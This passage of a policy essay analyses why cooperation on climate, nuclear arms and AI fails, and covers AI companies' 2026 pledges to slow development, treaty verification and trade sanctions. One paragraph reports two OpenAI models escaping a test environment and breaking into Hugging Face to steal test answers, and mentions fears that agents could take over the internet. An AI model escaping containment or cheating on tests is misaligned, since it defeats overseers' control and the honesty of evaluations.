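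Melnick's second test used American elections, which change what other countries expect a large emitter to do. If countries were free riding, they should pass more climate laws after a victory for Donald Trump and fewer after one for Joe Biden. Other countries' lawmaking hardly changed after Trump won in 2016. After Biden won in 2020, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points; the average over the whole period was around 12 per cent.

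Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile. Suppose a country's benefit is *v* times the square root of the total effort that it and a neighbour make, and each unit of its own effort costs it 0.5. The country does best when the total is *v*². If it believes that *v* is 3, it wants a total of 9, so it contributes 5 units when the neighbour contributes 4. If the neighbour goes up to 5, the country cuts its own effort to 4, which is free riding. But if it infers from the neighbour's extra effort that *v* is 3.5, it wants a total of 12.25 and raises its own effort to 7.25. Free riding and learning are always both present, and learning can have the stronger effect.

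The results are suggestive but not conclusive, and Melnick presents them as correlations. The main estimate for 2020 uses more than four years of lawmaking on each side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic and the new pledges made before the 2021 climate summit. Passing a law is also easier than cutting emissions. Still, if optimism spreads between countries, publicising successful policies may do more good than threatening countries that lag behind.

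### Countries that might gain from warming

Both sides of this dispute usually assume that warming harms everyone. Gazmararian and Milner (2022), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming*, question that assumption. They use an economic model in which people adapt to higher temperatures by moving, trading and investing elsewhere. The model projects that Brazil, India, Nigeria and Spain will lose, while Canada, Norway and Russia may gain. The United States and China are on the borderline.

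A government that expects to gain from warming doesn't want the public good that other countries' emissions cuts would provide, so its refusal to cut emissions isn't free riding, and inspections wouldn't change its mind. Gazmararian and Milner found that after climate disasters, countries facing losses were more likely to adopt climate policies, while countries expecting gains were not. Cities behaved similarly after extreme temperatures. The cities' response is hard to explain by pure self-interest, since no city can noticeably change its own climate, but it makes sense if disasters change what voters want.

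It is unclear how many governments have such an interest, because the damage estimates differ so much. Gazmararian and Milner's model puts the United States near the point where the gains and losses from warming cancel out, whereas Bilal and Känzig expect a further 2°C of warming to halve American output. American reluctance could reflect a real conflict of interests with India if the first estimate is right, but would be a costly mistake if the second is.

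### Luke Kemp's case against the few

The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp sees a conflict between a few powerful actors and everyone else. In "Agents of Doom", an article for the BBC, he argued that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies have the same source. CSER, the university's centre for research on existential risk, quotes his description of that source as "secretive, unchecked, power". In an interview in the Burlington Gazette, *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blamed the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry. He denies that humanity as a whole or human nature is to blame.

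His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) traces this far back in history. A "Goliath" is a society of hierarchies that those at the top enforce by violence. The first arose where rulers could seize a resource such as grain that was easy to see, steal and store, where a small group could monopolise the best weapons, and where people could not easily leave. Kemp sees modern counterparts to these conditions in data, nuclear weapons and mass surveillance.

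Kemp accepts that arms races happen and may end in nuclear war, but he argued on the podcast The Great Simplification that they trap only certain kinds of people and organisations. Ordinary people in laboratory games usually manage a shared resource well once they can talk to each other. Those who defect most are people with manipulative or callous personalities and people trained in economics, who expect others to defect. Kemp suggests that ExxonMobil or a great power, if it were a person, would look like someone with a manipulative or callous personality.

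Kemp also points out that supposed rivals work together when it suits them, which he says looks more like a racket than an arms race. Oil companies compete for customers but lobby jointly against climate policy. The Israeli company NSO sold its phone-hacking software to governments hostile to Israel, with official approval.

He proposes spreading power, above all through juries of randomly chosen citizens. He thinks a jury overseeing Exxon in the 1980s would not have let the company bury its own climate research. He also thinks a jury in 1945 would have blocked the first atomic test, given that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb and some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

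The Exxon example is convincing because jurors would have had nothing to gain from secrecy. The nuclear test example is much less convincing. Physicists had calculated beforehand that the test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, and the United States was still at war with Japan. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings.

Ordinary people don't always choose restraint when they get the chance. In 1962, almost two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in Switzerland. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon pricing in 2016 and again in 2018. Oil companies spent about $31 million fighting the 2018 proposal, which supports Kemp's view. But the 2016 proposal lost by a wider margin, with far less industry money against it. These votes count only partly against him, because jurors who hear evidence for several days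 may judge differently from voters in a referendum.

His reading of the experiments is also too generous. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were not ruthless corporations and could communicate, yet they failed when the threshold was uncertain. Nate Hagens, the podcast's host, also objected that if oil companies are like drug pushers, the rest of us are the users. Consumers want cheap fuel, and a government that took over every oil company would still have to deal with that demand.

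### Would spreading power make a race worse?

More competitors often make a race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. How much this counts against Kemp depends on how power is spread. Breaking up a leading AI company or publishing its models lets more people take a dangerous step, while a jury lets more people stop one.

In an example of the unilateralist's curse, five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful system as safe, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. Splitting each company in two raises that to 65 per cent. If instead each of the five needs the consent of its own jury, and juries make the same mistake 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The last figure is optimistic, because a jury relying on the company's own experts would often repeat their mistake.

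The same distinction applies to nuclear weapons. Giving the bomb to more countries would spread power among states, but it would also increase the number of leaders who could start a nuclear war. Requiring an American president to get a second official's consent before a nuclear first strike would spread power without increasing that number.

A jury's veto binds only the company or country the jury oversees. An American jury could not stop foreign rivals, and like American voters, it might approve a project that endangers everyone else. Kemp sees no reason why assemblies could not work on a larger scale, but a global one with power over the United States or China would first need their agreement. His remedy therefore still faces the cooperation problem it was meant to replace.

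Even so, Kemp is right to object to the easiest way of ending a race, which is to let one company or country win. A single AI developer would have no rival to fear and could take more care, but it could also use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make itself impossible to remove.

### Perhaps they disagree about the danger

Parties that expect no catastrophe have little reason to want restraint, however much they trust each other. Views on AI are especially far apart. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, expect that building it with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, *The Problem*, 2025). *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to technologies that transformed society,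 such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold much of that view. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They criticise those who rely mainly on slowing AI progress to keep society safe, though they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more effort put into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm.

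They do take AI's risks seriously. But someone who expects such bottlenecks has less reason to fear a sudden catastrophe, and so less to gain from a pause. Suppose two developers would each gain 10 more from racing together than from pausing together, through earlier medicines and profits, and would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe added by racing | Value to each of racing together instead of pausing together |
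|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 5% | −40 |

A developer that believes the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent sees a joint pause as a gain of 40. One that believes it is 0.1 per cent sees the same pause as a loss of 9 and would refuse it even with perfect inspections. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because only the first prefers a joint pause to none. They could still make a deal, since both would expect to gain if the worried developer paid the other 20 to pause.

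Resilience appeals to people on both sides of this disagreement, and it needs less cooperation. A country that protects its own hospitals and power grid keeps most of the benefit, whatever its rivals do. But if Bensinger and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a resilient power grid will not protect anyone from it.

Disagreement about the risk only partly explains why coordination on AI is hard. The heads of three leading developers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI and kept building it, so either they did not fully believe the statement or they had other reasons to continue. Disagreement may explain more about the behavior of investors and governments, who decide how much money and electricity the developers get.

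Few governments dispute that the planet is warming, although Trump called climate change a "con job" at the United Nations in 2025. Governments disagree more about how much warming will hurt them. Everyone agrees that a nuclear war would be terrible, but they disagree about whether nuclear arsenals make one less likely.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to different expectations and a different remedy.

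| Main obstacle | AI | Climate | Nuclear weapons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding or mistrust | Developers slow down once they can see that rivals have | Countries cut more when staying out of a treaty is costly | Rivals cut when each can inspect the other | Inspections, penalties and rewards |
| Conflict at home | Rules tighten when people who lose from AI organise | Policy changes with elections and as clean industries grow | Arsenals last where they bring jobs and contracts | Compensation for losers, support for winners |
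| Concentrated power | Companies take fewer risks when outsiders can veto them | Producers hide less under outside control | Leaders who need consent make fewer threats | Citizens' juries and shared control |
| Disagreement about danger | Restraint follows accidents or convincing tests | Places act after learning they face damage | Limits follow near misses | Research, shared tests and forecasts |

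Much of the evidence fits several explanations. Cheaper solar power leads to more climate action if the obstacle is free riding, because cutting emissions costs less. It also does so if the obstacle is domestic conflict, because more companies profit from clean energy. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. Both leaders may have learned from the crisis how dangerous their arsenals were, or each may have learned that the other wanted to avoid war.

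An enforceable offer of joint restraint would be a better test. A developer that races only because it fears its rivals should accept a pause that binds all of them and is verified by inspectors. One that sees little danger should refuse unless someone pays it. One whose owners mainly want power might accept only if the rules kept it in the lead, and critics already suspect AI companies of wanting such rules. If the developers accepted but a government blocked the deal to protect jobs or tax income, a conflict of interests within that country would be the more likely explanation.

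Putin's offer to keep to New START's limits for another year was a weaker test of this kind because it did not restore inspections. But American opponents of an extension were also worried about China, and better inspections of Russian missiles would not have addressed that concern.

For climate change, the two explanations are fairly easy to combine. Domestic conflict probably better explains which countries act and when, while free riding helps explain why even willing countries do far less than would be best for the world. A treaty that ignores coal regions will fail in parliament, but even a country that wins those regions over will still cut emissions too little if it counts only its own benefits.

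The order of the remedies matters more with AI. Inspectors are of little use while one of the main parties sees nothing worth preventing, so shared tests of what AI systems can do may have to come first. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, which would give early warning if they have underestimated the danger. Such tests could narrow the disagreement without requiring anyone to pause, but if they take years, any resulting agreement may come too late.

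## Can the powerful bind themselves?

In 2026 the leaders of four large American AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow. By early December one of the companies had postponed a training run and two had arranged to admit outside evaluators, but no measurement showed that progress had slowed. The United States and China had set up a hotline and promised to talk, but arrangements that would bind either country were only proposals.

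### From a June essay to a September pledge

In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of its research it had handed to its own model, Claude. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model in April proposed a better step than the researcher in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for its best model in November. (When researchers had chosen well, the models did better only about a fifth of the time.)

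Anthropic worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Small flaws in a model's goals could then grow with each generation, while people understood each new model less.

Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mainly change who was in front. In effect, Anthropic was describing the race as a stag hunt.

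In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

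Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong.

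Rival executives responded to the essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work.

### How far can America slow down alone?

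Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

For this last step, Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests before a model's release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

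Until China joins, Amodei accepts a strict limit on how much American companies can slow down. If they slow by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Suppose the lead is three months, about how far the best Chinese open-weight model lags behind, and Chinese developers keep their pace. American developers would use up that lead if they stopped for three months, worked at half speed for six months, or worked at three-quarters speed for a year.

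That is much less time than Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also wants to keep export controls on chips, which would lengthen the lead. But the controls give China a reason to distrust the agreement he hopes to reach with it.

The limit also depends on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts the danger without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If being a few months behind would do little harm, American companies could slow down for longer than Amodei allows.

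### Suspicion, and a lawsuit

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies. Refusing the dare would not have proved this, because a company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still be unwilling to accept one alone, as in any prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the companies' position in those terms in July.

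Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives for years, was suspicious for another reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that hold back its rivals. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. The sale went ahead in November and raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

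Others doubt the warnings themselves. After the June essay, Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thought the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, takes the danger very seriously. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that by racing to the front to set a good example, Anthropic makes its rivals race too.

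Amodei (2026) replied to such criticism on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leader can also spread good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice. This could work well for practices that attract staff and are easy to adopt, but a rival seems less likely to give up months of progress to recruit a few more engineers.

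Antitrust law is a more concrete obstacle. It exists partly because a few companies can easily cooperate at the expense of everyone else, for instance by agreeing to produce less. A pact to delay new models could look similar to a court, even if its purpose was to protect the public. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

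American courts usually require more evidence of a conspiracy than rivals saying or doing similar things, so the claim may well fail. But the risk of such suits gives company lawyers a reason to advise against meeting with rivals. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

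Altman is right about safety work that a company can do alone. A joint limit on the pace of development is much riskier legally, but it is the part of the plan that would solve the collective-action problem. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of the legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

### What the companies had done by December

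| Pledge or proposal | Conduct by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic admitted six people from METR; OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations |
| Slower development | Anthropic postponed one training run by at least six weeks |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait |
| Common limits for all companies | No binding agreement |
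| Agreement with China | A hotline and a dialogue, with no limits on development |

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Under terms announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Evaluators can therefore warn the public but cannot stop a training run. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

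An earlier METR study shows both the value and the limits of access. Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They could publish their main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. That is a sensible worry for a company in a race, but the redactions mean rivals must trust METR's account of much of what it saw.

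METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

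The study cannot show whether the September pledge changed anything, because most of its data predate the pledge. Later evidence gives no sign of a slowdown. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. If that continues, it will be hard to tell whether a future slowdown is working.

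The clearest act of restraint was Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which Amodei revealed in his second essay. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

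The delay is a partial answer to Sacks, because Anthropic accepted a setback that no law required. But it has only a small effect on the overall pace. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in two, stopping all work for six weeks would reduce that year's progress to about 21 months' worth at the old pace. Postponing pretraining would slow progress less than that, because the company can keep improving the models it already has.

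Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the new model makes such research a fifth faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take just under 12 with the new one, so the wait sets researchers back a little over two days. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, that would mean a delay of 10 to 15 days for each new model. The main benefit may be the time to test a model before it helps design its successor.

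Before the September pledge, OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. The US government had also shown that it could interrupt the companies. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

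It is doubtful that the companies would accept a much stronger limit. In June Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A verified worldwide pause would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. The other two reasons amount to a judgement that AI is worth building now, which inspections of his rivals would not change.

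### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have made less progress than the companies. After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't make either country take fewer risks in developing AI.

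Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI under human control at all times. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

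Even if both governments keep their word, these commitments would not reach the first rung of Amodei's ladder, because they don't ban any civilian use of AI in either country. It is also nearly impossible for outsiders to check a promise about military decisions. An inspector can't tell whether an officer who approved a strike really considered it or just accepted a computer's recommendation.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

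The most detailed proposal for stopping the race is much stricter. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues. The paper contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would last until people could develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without catastrophic risk. People could still use existing AI.

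The draft would forbid developers from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers could carry out somewhat smaller training runs under supervision. Anyone with a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility.

Some arithmetic helps explain the figure of 16. An H100 running at a realistic 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

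| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 month |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours |

Small laboratories and universities could therefore keep a few chips without much danger, but inspectors would have to watch a large data centre constantly. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month. A run a thousand times larger would take it about 80 years, so small-scale cheating would not put a country at today's frontier.

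Better methods could weaken a limit on computing power. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after three years a permitted run could do what now takes 27 times as much. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Members would put increasing pressure on violators and on countries outside the treaty, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and allowing force as a last resort.

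The ban on research is the part most open to objection. Algorithms are harder to track than chips, which are heavy, expensive and made in few places, because an algorithm can fit in a notebook. To enforce the ban, governments would have to monitor what scientists work on, a power they could easily misuse. Without the ban, though, the limit on training would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that AI will spread slowly through society would also see huge drawbacks in the treaty and little benefit.

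### What inspectors could check

Each possible agreement requires inspectors to check different things, and the most useful ones are the hardest to check.

| Agreement | What inspectors must establish | What they can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous uses | Whether models help make, for example, biological weapons | Test public models, but not secret ones |
| Tests before release | Whether a developer released the same model that it had tested | Follow the process inside companies that let them in |
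| Speed limit on self-improvement | How much of the research AI does, and how fast | Interview staff and read internal records, with uncertain results |
| Cap on training | How many chips exist, where they are and what they compute | Find large data centres, but not see what runs inside |

Anthropic's June essay explains why a cap on AI training is harder to verify than a missile treaty. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and developers use the same chips for ordinary business. A developer that cheated could also take the lead while everyone else waited. Nuclear rivals took decades to build inspections and the trust behind them, and Anthropic doubts that AI developers have that long.

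*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips have been used to train. Each chip would regularly store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to see whether the record matched the fingerprints. They would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a secret run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, checking 300 chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

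Sampling only works on chips that inspectors know about. Epoch AI's median estimate is that enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 for 660 hidden clusters of 1,000 H100s each. A treaty would therefore need to register chips from the factory onwards, and probably to offer an amnesty to owners who declared smuggled ones. There are few chip factories, so governments could start registering new chips fairly soon. Fingerprints would take longer, because engineers must first make them secure against forgery by a government that has the chips in its possession.

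### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that rivals might hold each other back without trust or a treaty. They expected any great power to sabotage a rival's project before it produced AI that would let the rival dominate the world. The saboteur might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack data centres or their power supply with computer viruses, and finally bomb them. The three called this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the great powers.

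Suppose a country would gain 100 from dominance and must spend 10 to try for it. If rivals would stop it 95 per cent of the time, its expected gain is 5, less than the 10 it must spend, so it does not try. But to stop it, rivals must notice the project in time, dare to attack and succeed. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, they stop the project only 73 per cent of the time. The country's expected gain is then 27, more than it must spend, so it tries.

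The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. A government that wants to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI has to strike before the AI exists, relying on spies' estimates of how close it is. It could lose everything if it waits too long, but if it acts on a false alarm, it has needlessly attacked a nuclear-armed country. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised similar doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, published the same month.

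Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, rebuild a data centre or put the next one underground. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a rival may have only weeks to notice and respond. Threats of sabotage seem most credible against a huge, slow project that depends on a few sites, and much less credible against progress that comes mainly from better algorithms.

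Hendrycks and colleagues recommended ways to make the stand-off safer, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which steps would provoke which response. They also thought inspections could help. A country that is holding back needs a way to convince its rivals of that, or they may attack it by mistake. Governments that rely on threats of sabotage would therefore need much of the same verification as a treaty, and would have to arrange it while preparing to attack each other's data centres.

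## Can penalties and rewards make restraint pay?

Sabotage is an extreme way to make a rival's dangerous project not worth pursuing. Governments can also use milder tools, such as refusing to trade with countries outside a treaty, paying countries to join, or making companies pay for the harm they cause. Trade restrictions and payments helped save the ozone layer. They have achieved much less against climate change so far, and for AI such tools are mostly still proposals.

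### How the Montreal Protocol succeeded

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam before scientists found that they destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to limit them, and every UN member later ratified it. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the whole world by 2010.

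Barrett was a doctoral student in economics at the time. He told Gorecki, in *Scott Barrett is Not Hopeful About Climate Change, But He is Determined*, that the news stunned him because his training had taught him that such an agreement would not happen. He now credits the treaty's design, which limits both the production and the use of CFCs, so countries that only import them have to act too. Members restrict trade in CFCs with non-members. Rich members also pay into a fund that covers poorer members' compliance costs.

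The 100-country example shows what the trade restriction does. Cutting costs a country 3.5 and brings every country a benefit of 1. Suppose that members now refuse to trade with non-members, and that both sides lose 0.05 for each pair of countries that stops trading. A country deciding whether to join then faces these payoffs:

| Other countries that have joined | Free trade: join | Free trade: stay out | Restricted trade: join | Restricted trade: stay out |
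|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −7.45 | 0 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 45.05 | 47.5 |
| 75 | 72.5 | 75 | 71.3 | 71.25 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 | 96.5 | 94.05 |

With free trade, staying out of an agreement is always better by 2.5. With restricted trade, joining is better once 75 others have joined, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which either everyone joins or nobody does. Barrett develops this distinction in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), and argues in lecture slides that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination.

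This threat is also easier to believe than a threat to stop cutting, because each of the other 99 countries loses only 0.05 by refusing to trade with a country that quits, and gains 1 if that country comes back.

The treaty still had to attract enough members to pass the tipping point, so its negotiators delayed its start until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. No country therefore risked being bound by a treaty with too few members.

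CFCs were an unusually easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to the clear link with skin cancer, the scientific consensus and the availability of reasonable substitutes. The expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and some influential ones would have gained by acting alone, which made the countries what Olson calls a privileged group. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the substitutes. The trade restrictions also kept factories from moving to non-members and exporting from there. With so much else in the treaty's favour, it is hard to know how much the restrictions added, especially as members hardly had to use them.

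### What fossil fuels and AI lack

| | CFCs | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Many, and new ones can replace those that stop | A few leaders, with followers months behind |
| Substitutes | Good ones within years | Good for electricity and cars, poorer for steel and aircraft | Narrower AI systems for some uses |
| What members could refuse to trade | One group of chemicals and goods containing it | Most goods, since making them takes energy | Advanced chips; software is easy to copy |
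| Gain from acting alone | Yes, for some large countries | Disputed | Doubtful while rivals continue |

A CFC-style trade ban on fossil fuels would disrupt most of the world economy. In an earlier article, Barrett warned that trade restrictions strong enough to hold a climate treaty together might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate agreements on individual gases and sectors. One such agreement is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons. These gases do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

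For AI, the natural equivalent is the advanced chip. The countries that control the supply could sell chips only to those that accept limits on AI development, and countries left out would lose a lot. American export controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept limits, because adopting safety rules would not lift them. A conditional offer would do more for cooperation, although it would become less attractive as China learned to make better chips.

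### Nordhaus's climate club

Without a treaty, a self-interested country counts only its own share of the damage when it sets its carbon price. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) calculated that the average price would then be a fraction of the efficient price, which counts all the damage. That fraction is the sum of the squares of countries' shares of world output, which is 10 per cent for ten equal countries and about 12 per cent for the real world.

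Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum. They would put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, whether or not making it caused emissions. He rejected tariffs based on the carbon in each product because most emissions don't come from making traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

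He used the United States to illustrate the incentive, assuming that the carbon price was $25 and that all other high-income countries had joined. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
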